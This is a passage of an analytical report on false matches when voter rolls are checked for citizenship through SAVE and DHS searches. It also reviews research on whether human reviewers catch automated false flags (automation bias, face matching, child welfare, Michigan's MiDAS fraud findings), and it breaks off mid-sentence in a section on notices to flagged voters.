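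The share of flagged people found to be citizens also depends on whether unsettled cases are counted. In Denton County, Texas, staff settled 26 of 84 cases and found 12 citizens, which is 14% of all the flags but 46% of the settled ones. The 14% is the true share only if everyone else is a noncitizen, and the 46% holds for all the flags only if the unsettled cases would split the same way. Neither assumption is safe, because cases are easy to settle when a citizen has a passport or a noncitizen said on the form that they weren't a citizen, and harder otherwise.

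### The government's defense

Broderick told ProPublica and the Tribune that USCIS had planned and tested the new SAVE properly and that states were responsible for deciding how to use its results. CNN reported that DHS requires states that use SAVE on their voter rolls to investigate its matches further. Missouri's secretary of state, Denny Hoskins, said no system is completely accurate but his office was working to get it right.

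SAVE could also make voting easier for many citizens. The Institute for Responsive Government's *An Updated Federal System to Verify Voter Citizenship* (2025) pointed out that no single federal system had been able to verify the eligibility of every citizen, and that this gap had led to proposals for burdensome document requirements. If SAVE can confirm most people's citizenship without involving them, a state has less reason to ask everyone for a passport or birth certificate. This benefit doesn't depend on precision, as long as the state doesn't treat unconfirmed people as noncitizens.

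The rule requiring further investigation protects voters only if states follow it. Before verifying the flags, Missouri told counties to stop flagged people from voting. When reporters asked Hoskins whether this was a problem, he said it was a "good point". The Brennan Center argues that DHS has failed to make sure election offices complete the required checks.

Sending the problem to the states can also leave it to people with worse information. USCIS has access to naturalization records and passport data, while a county clerk may have only the registration form. If USCIS can't find proof that Kim naturalized, his clerk probably can't either without asking him.

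### The claim of 250,000 noncitizens

In July 2026, DHS said that more than 250,000 noncitizens were illegally registered to vote in California, Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Nevada, about nine times SAVE's total. President Trump repeated the claim in a televised address. These states hadn't used SAVE to check their rolls, so DHS had searched their public voter files itself. California accounted for as many as 190,832 of the people DHS counted, according to *After DHS Release of Noncitizens on Voter Rolls, How Have States Responded?* (Lucas, 2026).

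DHS hasn't published its full method, and accounts of it conflict. Lucas lists Social Security numbers among the details that DHS matched, but public voter files don't include them. Joffe-Block and Parks reported that federal officials told Nevada they had used names, birth dates, addresses and phone numbers. David Becker, an elections expert, told reporters that an official at a White House briefing he attended had said the comparisons used commercial data, according to PolitiFact.

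NPR's *Trump's noncitizen voter data remains a mystery* (2026) describes one way these accounts might fit together. DHS may have used a data broker's files to add Social Security numbers to the public voter records. If those files gave a voter someone else's number, DHS would then look up the wrong person's immigration status. Such a search can produce false matches as well as flags based on out-of-date records. Longtime HSI staff had warned that searching voter lists with their databases would produce mismatches and wildly inflated results, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by News From The States.

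DHS qualified its numbers when states asked about them. It had announced close to 16,000 noncitizens in Nevada, but in August an official told the state that this was "the ceiling" and that someone still had to review each voter by hand. The next day, DHS sent the ID numbers of 185 voters it was confident were noncitizens, about 1% of the original number, and said that more than 14,000 others needed further review. Nevada later said that all 185 were citizens.

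Nevada also had trouble checking the claims. Democracy Docket reported that one dataset from DHS had just four columns: a case number, a state, whether the person was a citizen, and whether the finding was confirmed or pending. DHS refused to say which details it had matched for the 185 voters. Without those details, Nevada couldn't tell whether DHS had found an old record of the right person or a record of someone else.

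DHS officials told Pennsylvania they did not have high confidence that the 14,576 people in its letter were noncitizens, according to Democracy Docket's *DHS lacks ‘high confidence’ in its Pennsylvania noncitizen voter roll claims*. The department's press release had called the 250,000 people potential noncitizens, but CNN noted that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin left out the word "potential" in public remarks. Mullin also threatened to prosecute election officials who didn't respond adequately to the department's information.

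The Census Bureau's *Noncitizen Voting in the 2020 Election* is another federal attempt to count noncitizen voters by linking records. The bureau readily identified more than 128 million of nearly 160 million voters as citizens with high confidence, leaving about 30 million whose status was harder to establish. Misclassifying 1% of that group as noncitizens would add 300,000 false cases to the count.

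Former Census Bureau employees criticized the brief in OPB's *Experts raise alarms over Census Bureau report Trump is touting* (2026). Misty Heggeness, an economist whose work the brief cites, worried that it named no author, which is unusual for the bureau. Amy O'Hara, who used to run the bureau's center for research on administrative records, warned that mismatched files could inflate the number of noncitizens. She also said the brief gave no measures of variance, so readers can't tell how uncertain its results are.

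### The lawsuit over the expansion

Voting rights groups sued over the new SAVE, arguing that USCIS had expanded it without first telling the public, as the law requires, how it would collect, store and use the data. In June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily blocked the 2025 changes in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. DHS objected that the ruling risked letting ineligible voters dilute citizens' votes.

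On 25 September 2026, the Supreme Court allowed the changes to resume, so states could again search by Social Security number and upload records in bulk. But they had little time to act on the results before the midterms. The federal quiet period had already begun, and Votebeat explained that federal law limited what the administration could do before the vote. Missouri continued to use SAVE to review voters' eligibility.

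Stephen Richer of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also expected the order to have little effect on how officials run elections. He added in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It's Not as Big a Deal* (2026) that it might even slightly improve the accuracy of the rolls. Whether it does depends on what counties do with the flags now that the election and its quiet period are over.

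## Do human reviewers catch false flags? Evidence from experiments

A clerk can approve a false flag because the case is too hard, as it was in Daniel Kim's county, or because the clerk defers to the computer despite good evidence that the flag is wrong. Such deference would have occurred in Boone County, Missouri, if the office had canceled the registration of a flagged man whom its own staff had registered at a naturalization ceremony.

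Warning clerks not to trust the computer too much can reduce only the errors that come from deferring to it. To identify those errors, researchers need to know how people judge the same cases without the computer's advice, and many experiments on automation bias lack that comparison.

### Flight simulators in the 1990s

Research on automation bias began with cockpits. In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the first direct comparison of people doing the same cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Skitka describes the study in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

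Eighty students flew a simple simulator for a little over an hour. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and told them which button to press. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on 6 others.

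Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events it did not announce (41%), while students without it missed an average of 0.18 (3%). Psychologists call it an error of omission when people fail to act because the computer raises no alarm. Following a wrong instruction from the computer is an error of commission, and a clerk who approves a false flag makes this kind of error. Students with the aid made an average of 3.92 errors of commission out of a possible 6 (65%).

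The evidence on omission is stronger because both groups faced the same events. Students without the aid got no instructions, so the experiment can't show how often they would have pressed the wrong button on their own. Overall, students did better with the aid, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 without it.

Professional pilots made errors of commission too. In a simulated flight described by Aviation Today, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

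These old results don't transfer neatly to an election office. A pilot who suspects a fire has to act fast, and shutting down one engine may feel like the cautious choice. Canceling a registration is rarely urgent. But one of Skitka's later experiments should worry any office that relies on a second signature. Putting two students in the cockpit instead of one didn't reduce either kind of error. (The second student also had multiplication problems to solve.)

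### How hard false matches are to spot

Face recognition makes it easier to measure the difficulty of the reviewer's task separately from deference to the software. The software gives two photographs a similarity score and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could spot the remaining false matches.

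The researchers ran passport-style photos of about 2,100 people through four commercial algorithms. At three levels of strictness, they picked the pairs of different people that each algorithm scored as most alike. They asked 801 untrained reviewers to judge 12 pairs each, nine of different people and three of the same person. The reviewers never saw the algorithm's result, so they couldn't defer to it.

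| How often the algorithm wrongly matches two different people | False matches that reviewers accepted | Reviewers' sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 21% | 1.24 |

Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well reviewers tell true matches from false ones, and is zero for someone guessing at random. Researchers calculate it by converting the acceptance rates for true and false matches into positions on a normal curve and subtracting the second from the first. The reviewers accepted 67% of true matches, which is 0.44 standard deviations above the middle of the curve. They accepted 8.5% of the easiest false matches, which is 1.37 below it, so their sensitivity for those matches was 1.81.

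Reviewers caught 91.5% of false matches at the loosest level and 79% at the strictest. Their error rate more than doubled, but the paper's discussion overstates the decline in detection by saying it dropped by more than half.

Reviewers did worse at the strictest level because the algorithm had already rejected every pair with an obvious difference, leaving only close lookalikes. Kim's clerk had the same problem because the software had sent the clerk only records that agreed.

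Even so, reviewers accept far fewer false matches in total when the algorithm's setting is strict. If an algorithm compares 10 million pairs of different people with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, it produces 10,000 false matches, and reviewers with the error rates in the table would accept about 880 of them. With a rate of 1 in 100,000, it produces 100 false matches, and they would accept about 21.

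These reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches. Suppose they checked 45 correct flags and 100 false ones, the same mix as in the earlier voter-roll example. With their error rate at the strictest level, they would keep 30 correct flags and 21 false ones. Precision would rise from 31% to 59%, but they would dismiss 15 correct flags.

All these rates are based on a small number of faces. The strictest level had only nine different pairs, so a few unusual lookalikes could have changed the result. The four algorithms seemed to differ at that level, where reviewers accepted between about 17% and 29% of their false matches, but each supplied only three pairs. The researchers deliberately chose the most similar pairs, so reviewers should do better on typical false matches at the same settings.

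Police searches are harder in other ways. The photos are often worse than passport pictures, and the software may return a list of candidates from a huge gallery, which is more likely to contain a close lookalike. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which people compared a photo with eight candidates chosen by an algorithm and were right less than 70% of the time.

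US police have arrested the wrong person after searches like these. Photo experiments can explain only part of these mistakes, because detectives can look for other evidence, such as an alibi, before making an arrest.

### What the algorithm's verdict adds

Howard and colleagues gave 12 difficult pairs of faces to volunteers in Maryland and analyzed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or another human. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels got one label and the other half got the opposite, so the labels gave no information about whether the faces matched.

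| Label | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

A wrong "same person" label made people more likely to accept a false match, but most of the errors came from the difficulty of the task. Volunteers with no label accepted 19% of false matches, about three-quarters of the rate with the wrong label.

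The labels changed how much similarity people needed to see before they called two faces a match. For a borderline pair, the label could move someone from "not sure" to "somewhat certain". Sensitivity was about the same with and without the labels, so the volunteers who saw them seem to have looked just as carefully as the others. Telling reviewers to look more carefully may therefore not help much.

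The supposed source of the label made no difference either, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than said they distrusted a computer's. This suggests that people rely on an earlier decision whether a person or a computer made it. A county clerk might be influenced as much by the state having sent a name as by the software that produced it.

People may also trust labels that are wrong half the time less than a system that is usually right. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, used a real algorithm that judged about 93% of the face pairs correctly. The 94 participants did better with its help than without it, but when its prediction was wrong, they did worse than their unaided average. The algorithm was wrong on only 14 of the 192 pairs, and those pairs may also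 be harder for people, which could explain some of the drop.

On average, people using the algorithm were no more accurate than the algorithm alone. This may be partly because people also reject good advice. In *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) found that people using a simulated face-recognition system overruled many of its correct decisions.

In a second experiment, Kokje and colleagues varied how many of the pairs showed different people. When the share fell from 50% to 10% or 5%, participants became more willing to answer "match", though their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Each set of 40 pairs contained only four or two pairs of different people at those lower rates, so this is weak evidence about how well people catch rare errors. But it suggests that an election clerk who has got used to approving flags on a list of dead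 registrants may treat a list of suspected noncitizens the same way.

*COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that people relied more on an algorithm's decisions when masks made the faces harder to recognize. If reviewers of voter records behave the same way, they will rely most on the software when they have the least other evidence.

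### Deference in other kinds of work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and users' accountability. It cites, as one example, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment that asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted some of the errors. Half the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them.

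The extra work of typing a correction made participants less willing to disagree with the AI. They accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% in the other group, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for personal characteristics and time spent on the task.

This trade-off would be worse for a voter-roll search in which most flags are false, because a clerk who becomes less willing to overrule the software would approve many more false flags than correct ones.

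People who had been more positive about AI in a survey a week earlier also caught fewer errors. A bonus for the most accurate participants had no meaningful effect, though it was only £0.75 and went to the top 10%. Every participant saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors people would have made without them.

How often participants caught errors depended much more on the kind of error than on the typing. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke one of the reporting rules, even though the rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. Reviewing a citizenship flag can also require knowing the relevant rules. A clerk may see at once that two birth dates differ but not know the rules on citizenship through a parent.

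Medical specialists follow wrong advice too, though less often. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they looked at the same images again, this time with estimates from a real AI system. The researchers counted an answer as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a cutoff used in genetic testing.

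In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, experts reversed their judgment to agree with it. They went from wrong to right in 29 assessments and from right to wrong in 38 (7% of the 560). Yet the AI made their estimates more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. An average improvement can therefore hide new mistakes in individual cases.

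The 7% is hard to interpret because the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The rate must have been higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. But no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 38 answers might have changed anyway.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US public with cadets at the US Military Academy. Participants made an identification, and some then received AI advice that contradicted it. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of the cases counted, and cadets in 3.9%. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice, and the cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice.

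### Child-welfare workers who overruled wrong scores

Most of these experiments used hypothetical decisions, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied real ones. Workers at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored the family's risk in each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the tool labeled the report a mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

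A technical fault gave the tool some wrong inputs, such as zeros in place of real entries about a family's history. Most scores were still correct or close, but some were much too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what the workers had done, using data on about 11,800 reports from before and after the tool was introduced.

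The workers often noticed when scores were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. For reports that should have received the mandatory label, the investigation rate was about the same whatever score the tool displayed, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

A false flag is the opposite error, a score that is too high, and the workers were worse at catching those. They treated most of these reports much like correctly scored ones, except at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, and 57% of those that had received the label by mistake. The supervisor rule didn't stop them from overruling many wrong labels, but more than half still led to an investigation. (Some of those investigations may have been justified, since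 a lower score doesn't prove that a child was safe.)

Perhaps the workers looked harder for dangers the tool had missed than for signs that a family was safe, because overlooking an abused child would be much worse than making an unnecessary visit. By contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. In violent cases, the judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones.

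Officials may also overrule a computer more often for some groups than for others. Researchers use the term selective adherence for following advice that fits a stereotype and questioning advice that doesn't. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones. This pattern is consistent with selective adherence, and it helped widen the racial gap in incarceration. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool made racial disparities worse.

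This matters for false flags because review can create a disparity that the software didn't have. Suppose a search wrongly flags 100 voters named Smith and 100 named Kim. If clerks clear 90 of the Smiths but only 60 of the Kims, four times as many Kims will lose their registrations. An office that measured only its overall clearance rate would see 75% and miss the difference.

### Why the results differ

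The studies' results differ partly because the reviewers had different information. Allegheny workers had the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct information the tool had failed to read. These records gave them independent evidence against a wrong score. The face reviewers had only the same two photos the algorithm had compared.

People don't always use better evidence when they have it. The students in the flight simulator knew that their gauges were always right and still followed most of the aid's wrong instructions. They had to check the gauges while steering, though, and following the aid took only the press of a button.

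The effort needed to disagree therefore matters too. Beck and colleagues' participants overruled the AI less often when they had to type one number to do so. An election clerk might have to search old paper files, call another agency or track down the voter, while approving the flag may take a single click. The Allegheny workers also faced an obstacle, but many still overruled the tool. One difference is that they had to read every report to do their job, so they already had much of the information they needed to challenge the tool's score, while a clerk usually has to look for it.

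Expertise also seems to help. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. All four that didn't tested specialists on tasks that suited their expertise. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or special knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers often try to finish quickly, so the studies may partly have measured a lack of interest. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, specialists with more years of practice relied less on the AI.

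But the pilots who shut down a working engine were experts too. Knowing the subject may not be enough if people have little practice at questioning the computer. The Allegheny workers had learned to judge reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't tell whether people hired later, who had always worked with a score, would overrule it as readily.

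## Review in working offices: quotas, skipped checks and missing feedback

In most of those experiments, people could take their time, and the researchers knew which answers were right. Office staff often have to meet a quota and may never learn which of their decisions were wrong. Under these conditions, even a competent reviewer who doesn't especially trust computers can fail to notice that a flag is wrong.

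### Twelve minutes per person

In August 2026, USCIS told officers from its fraud-detection directorate to drop their other work and look for "unlawful voters", according to an anonymous whistleblower. Two Democratic senators published the account in September. The central allegation was that officers had to review 40 people a day, which left about 12 minutes to decide whether each person was a legal voter and to create a federal record of anyone who wasn't (Swenson, 2026, *DHS voter probe may break state laws and wrongly implicate US citizens*).

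According to a letter to DHS from the Office of Senator Alex Padilla (2026), the officers' only training was a video of about 1 hour and 45 minutes. The training materials warned that the lists would include US citizens. But officers allegedly had to accept the data DHS gave them, even when they believed it was wrong. Their records went into TECS, the border agency's law-enforcement database. A citizen with such a record might face extra questioning when returning from abroad, or a criminal investigation by HSI.

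A DHS spokesperson told the Associated Press that the investigations were "far from being rushed or untrained" and that officers carried them out "diligently and professionally". The quoted reply didn't give a different figure for the quota.

Twelve minutes may be enough for an easy case, such as a voter with a US passport on file, but it is probably too short for someone like Anthony Nel, who became a citizen through his parents. When GAO audited SAVE in 2017, a manual check typically took three to five working days, and the hardest cases took 10 to 20. Much of that may have been waiting time, but an officer with 12 minutes can't wait for a paper file to arrive.

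The quota alone could have pushed officers who were falling behind to clear people, because creating a record took extra work. But the whistleblower also alleged pressure from headquarters to create records. A second letter from the Office of Senator Alex Padilla (2026), to California's attorney general, quotes the disclosure as saying that officers had to rely on the registration and voting dates DHS supplied for that state. If so, a longer deadline wouldn't have helped much, because an officer who found a mistake in those dates couldn't have acted on it.

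### Checks that agencies skipped

GAO's audit found that agencies often skipped a check they were supposed to make. When SAVE's first, automated search couldn't settle a person's status, it prompted the agency to request a manual check. This happened in 14.1 million of 86.6 million searches between fiscal years 2012 and 2016. Agencies skipped the manual check in 8.5 million of those cases, or 60%. The share skipped rose from 53% in 2013 to 64% in 2016.

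USCIS required agencies to complete the manual check before denying a benefit based on SAVE's response. But it didn't record why agencies stopped before completing the check, so nobody knows how many of the 8.5 million people lost a benefit. Some agencies stopped because the applicant had withdrawn, shown different proof of status, or provided new documents to search with.

These reasons can't easily explain why some agencies almost never asked for a manual check. In 2016, seven agencies that skipped at least 98% of their manual checks accounted for a tenth of all skipped checks. Two were county offices responsible for elections. GAO found that SAVE's guidance sometimes described the manual check as mandatory and sometimes as optional, and that USCIS couldn't be sure users had taken the training that explained it. Only 4 of 40 monitored agencies improved.

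The 99% accuracy rate that USCIS reported at the time covered only the manual checks that agencies had requested, so an agency could skip every manual check without lowering the rate.

The audit mostly covers benefits and licensing offices, and it predates the 2025 changes that let states upload whole voter rolls. So it can't show how often election offices skip checks today, but it is a good reason not to assume that they follow DHS's rule to investigate SAVE's matches further.

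### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

Reviewers' expectations also affect what they find. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images had one and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also tend to miss more targets when targets are rare.

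People can also miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when a tenth were. The evidence is mixed, as Kokje and colleagues cite two other studies that found no significant difference in performance.

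Research on alarms suggests the opposite. Engineers usually set alarms to go off at the slightest sign of trouble, so most alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the result as the "cry wolf" phenomenon, in which operators trust the alarm less and respond to it more slowly or not at all. These findings are also mixed. In the driving experiments in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were mostly reliable.

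The two effects apply to different lists. If 5% of flags are false, a clerk sees 19 correct flags for every false one, learns to expect correct flags, and may miss the false ones. If 50% are false, neither kind is rare, and clerks have good reason to distrust the list. If 91% are false, as in Daniel Kim's state, correct flags are rare. In the fake-ID experiments in *You shall not pass*, people made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer, which suggests that clerks in Kim's state would tend to dismiss correct flags.

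To some extent, these habits are sensible. A clerk who wants to keep mistakes to a minimum should dismiss a flag only if the evidence in the file is sufficiently more likely for a false flag than for a correct one. The required ratio is:

(share of flags that are correct / share that are false) × (cost of a wrong dismissal / cost of a wrong approval)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the ratio is 1 when half the flags are false and 19 when 5% are. The table shows the results for a clerk with a sensitivity (*d*′) of 2, slightly better than the face reviewers achieved on the easiest false matches:

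| Share of flags that are false | Cost of a wrong dismissal, relative to a wrong approval | False flags approved | Correct flags dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 16% | 16% |
| 5% | Equal | 68% | 0.7% |
| 50% | Five times as high | 42% | 4% |
| 5% | Five times as high | 90% | 0.05% |

If 5% of flags are false and wrong approvals and wrong dismissals count equally, a clerk who makes the fewest possible mistakes will approve two-thirds of the false flags. In a list of 1,000 flags, that means 34 wrong approvals and about 6 wrong dismissals. If the clerk used the threshold suited to a list in which half the flags are false, wrong approvals would fall to 8, but the clerk would also dismiss about 150 correct flags. An office that judged clerks by total mistakes would therefore reward them for approving most false flags.

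Distrusting the list doesn't always protect the people on it. A driver can ignore a false alarm without harm, but Missouri barred flagged voters before checking the flags, so a clerk who dismissed the whole list and stopped opening files would have left eligible voters barred.

### Who gets the blame

The formula uses the clerk's own view of how bad each error is, which may not match the harm it does. A clerk who removes a citizen may hear nothing more about it, but one who keeps a noncitizen on the roll may face public criticism. Mullin's threat to prosecute election officials adds to the fear of keeping a noncitizen on. If clerks treat a wrong dismissal as five times as bad as a wrong approval, the table shows that they will approve 42% of false flags on the 50% list, instead of 16%.

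An office could also treat a wrongful removal as the worse error. If it counted one as 19 times as bad as a wrong dismissal, the required ratio for the 5% list would fall from 19 to 1, and the clerk would approve only 16% of false flags. Real clerks don't calculate like this, so the table is a better guide to the direction in which blame should change their decisions than to the size of the change.

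### Reviewers who never learn the outcome

In experiments, feedback usually makes people miss more rare errors, so telling clerks about their mistakes may not help. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies in which people missed more rare targets if they learned after each answer whether they were right. In one face-matching study, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, but only if they got this feedback. Feedback probably has this effect because it teaches people how rare the targets are, which makes them less willing to report one.

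That doesn't mean clerks are better off without feedback. People who get no feedback in an experiment may have little idea how common the targets are, but clerks often get a misleading idea from other sources, such as Virginia's assurances about Crosscheck. Clerks also hear from only some of the people they have wrongly flagged, and may mistake the number of complaints for the number of errors.

Suppose a clerk approves 1,000 flags, and a fifth of the people wrongly flagged object. In Wisconsin, about that share of the apparent false flags led to a returned postcard. If 5% of the flags are false, the clerk will hear from 10 people, and judging by complaints alone, the list will look 99% correct. If 50% are false, the clerk will hear from 100 people, and the list will still look 90% correct. In both cases the clerk never hears about most of the errors, so doesn't learn how unreliable the list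 is and has no reason to change.

The kind of feedback matters too. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer. Feedback that emphasized citizens removed by mistake might likewise make clerks more willing to dismiss flags, including correct ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Having two people search together didn't work. The only method that worked was inserting short runs with many targets and giving feedback during those runs, but it also increased false alarms.

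### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Several of these problems occurred together at Michigan's unemployment agency, which in October 2013 began using software called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what people had claimed. When the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 on paper.

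If the claimant didn't reply in time, the agency's rules treated the silence as proof of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a fraud finding, even if the claimant indicated that any mistake was unintentional. The software had no way to judge intent. After a fraud finding, the agency could demand the overpayment plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, and collect the money from tax refunds and wages.

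Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency established more than 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, over five times the yearly average. More than a thousand of the people accused filed for bankruptcy, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020).

One common error came from averaging. Employers reported wages by quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week. Suppose someone earns $1,300 a week for the first five weeks of a quarter, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight. Spreading the $6,500 over 13 weeks gives $500 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden $500 of earnings in each of the eight weeks without work, even though the record belongs to the right person and the total is accurate.

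The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had advised it to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. CSG proposed that examiners review each of the software's recommendations, and that a manager approve any decision that went against one. Like the supervisor rule in Allegheny County, this would have made disagreeing with the software harder than agreeing.

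Information about errors didn't circulate well inside the agency. In a later *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* opinion, the court described testimony from several managers. The head of overpayment collection didn't know about the alleged error rate and had no power to stop collections. When people called her unit to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service. The bankruptcy unit sent fraud cases to the state's lawyers but had no procedure for checking whether the findings were valid. The agency's director received updates on MiDAS at least every two weeks, yet said she had been unaware of any "issues" with it.

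A former director, who had moved to the agency's policy group, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules and that nobody had acted on his advice. In August 2015, after staff warned that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, the director at the time had the automatic decisions turned off. The following month, the US Labor Department told her that an automated system may not make fraud determinations.

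### Did staff involvement halve the errors?

The state later reviewed the fraud findings that people hadn't appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final counts:

| How the agency handled the case | Findings reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

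Reports about MiDAS often give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier stage of the review, when the state had checked just over 20,000 computer-only cases (Associated Press, 2017). For the final rate to be 85%, the state must have reversed about three-quarters of the remaining cases.

The two groups weren't comparable, so the difference in their error rates doesn't show that investigators cut the rate in half. The state didn't choose randomly which cases to refer, and its published counts don't show how it chose them. If it referred the cases with stronger evidence of fraud, that group would have had fewer errors even if investigators had approved every case.

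The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud finding, so it left out any false flags that investigators had dismissed. Of the 22,589 findings in the investigator group, the state reversed about 9,900 and upheld about 12,700. If 44% of the flags sent to investigators were false, they may have dismissed none of the false ones. If 85% were false and investigators approved every correct flag, they must have started with about 84,000 flags and dismissed 86% of the false ones. The published counts are consistent with both scenarios, although 84,000 referrals would be a lot for an agency that established 26,000 fraud cases in 2014.

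"Staff involvement" could also mean very little. The court noted that employees who decided cases could use the same rules as the software. In three fraud cases against Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, an employee's username appeared beside the opening of each case, but the software's label appeared beside the decisions. The system completed those steps within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. A witness for the agency still attributed the findings to an examiner.

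A person whose fraud finding was reversed may still have owed money. In most of the reversed cases, the state concluded that people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud, so the flags were still false as grounds for a fraud penalty. In other cases, the state may have reversed a finding only because an employer wouldn't supply weekly wage figures.

Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers the first 14,454 reviewed cases in which staff had some involvement. The agency had reversed 6,872 of them, or 47.5%. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had relied on averaging wages, which the Labor Department later disallowed. Without those reversals, the rate would have been about 13%. An investigator who followed the averaging rule would have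 repeated the software's mistake, however much time or care they gave the case.

In another 15% of the reversals, or about 1,000 cases, the agency changed its decision after it managed to reach the claimant and learned something that wasn't in its files.

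## Notices to flagged people, and what silence is taken to mean

Michigan's unemployment agency cleared about 1,000 people only after reaching them, because its files lacked the facts that settled their cases. A notice is supposed to collect such facts before any adverse action. It works only if the letter arrives, the person opens and understands it, and they can find proof and send it before the deadline. If any of these steps fails, many programs treat the person as ineligible.

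### The errors that nobody reports

Suppose an election office writes to 1,000 flagged voters, of whom 300 are eligible. Of the eligible voters, 95% get the letter. Of those, 65% open and understand it, 90% of those can find proof, and 72% of those send it in time. Multiplying these shares gives a response rate of 40% among eligible voters. The office clears 120 people and removes the other 880, of whom 180 were eligible.

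The office knows of 120 mistakes in 1,000 flags, so it sees an error rate of 12%. The true rate is 30%. The gap depends on how many eligible people respond:

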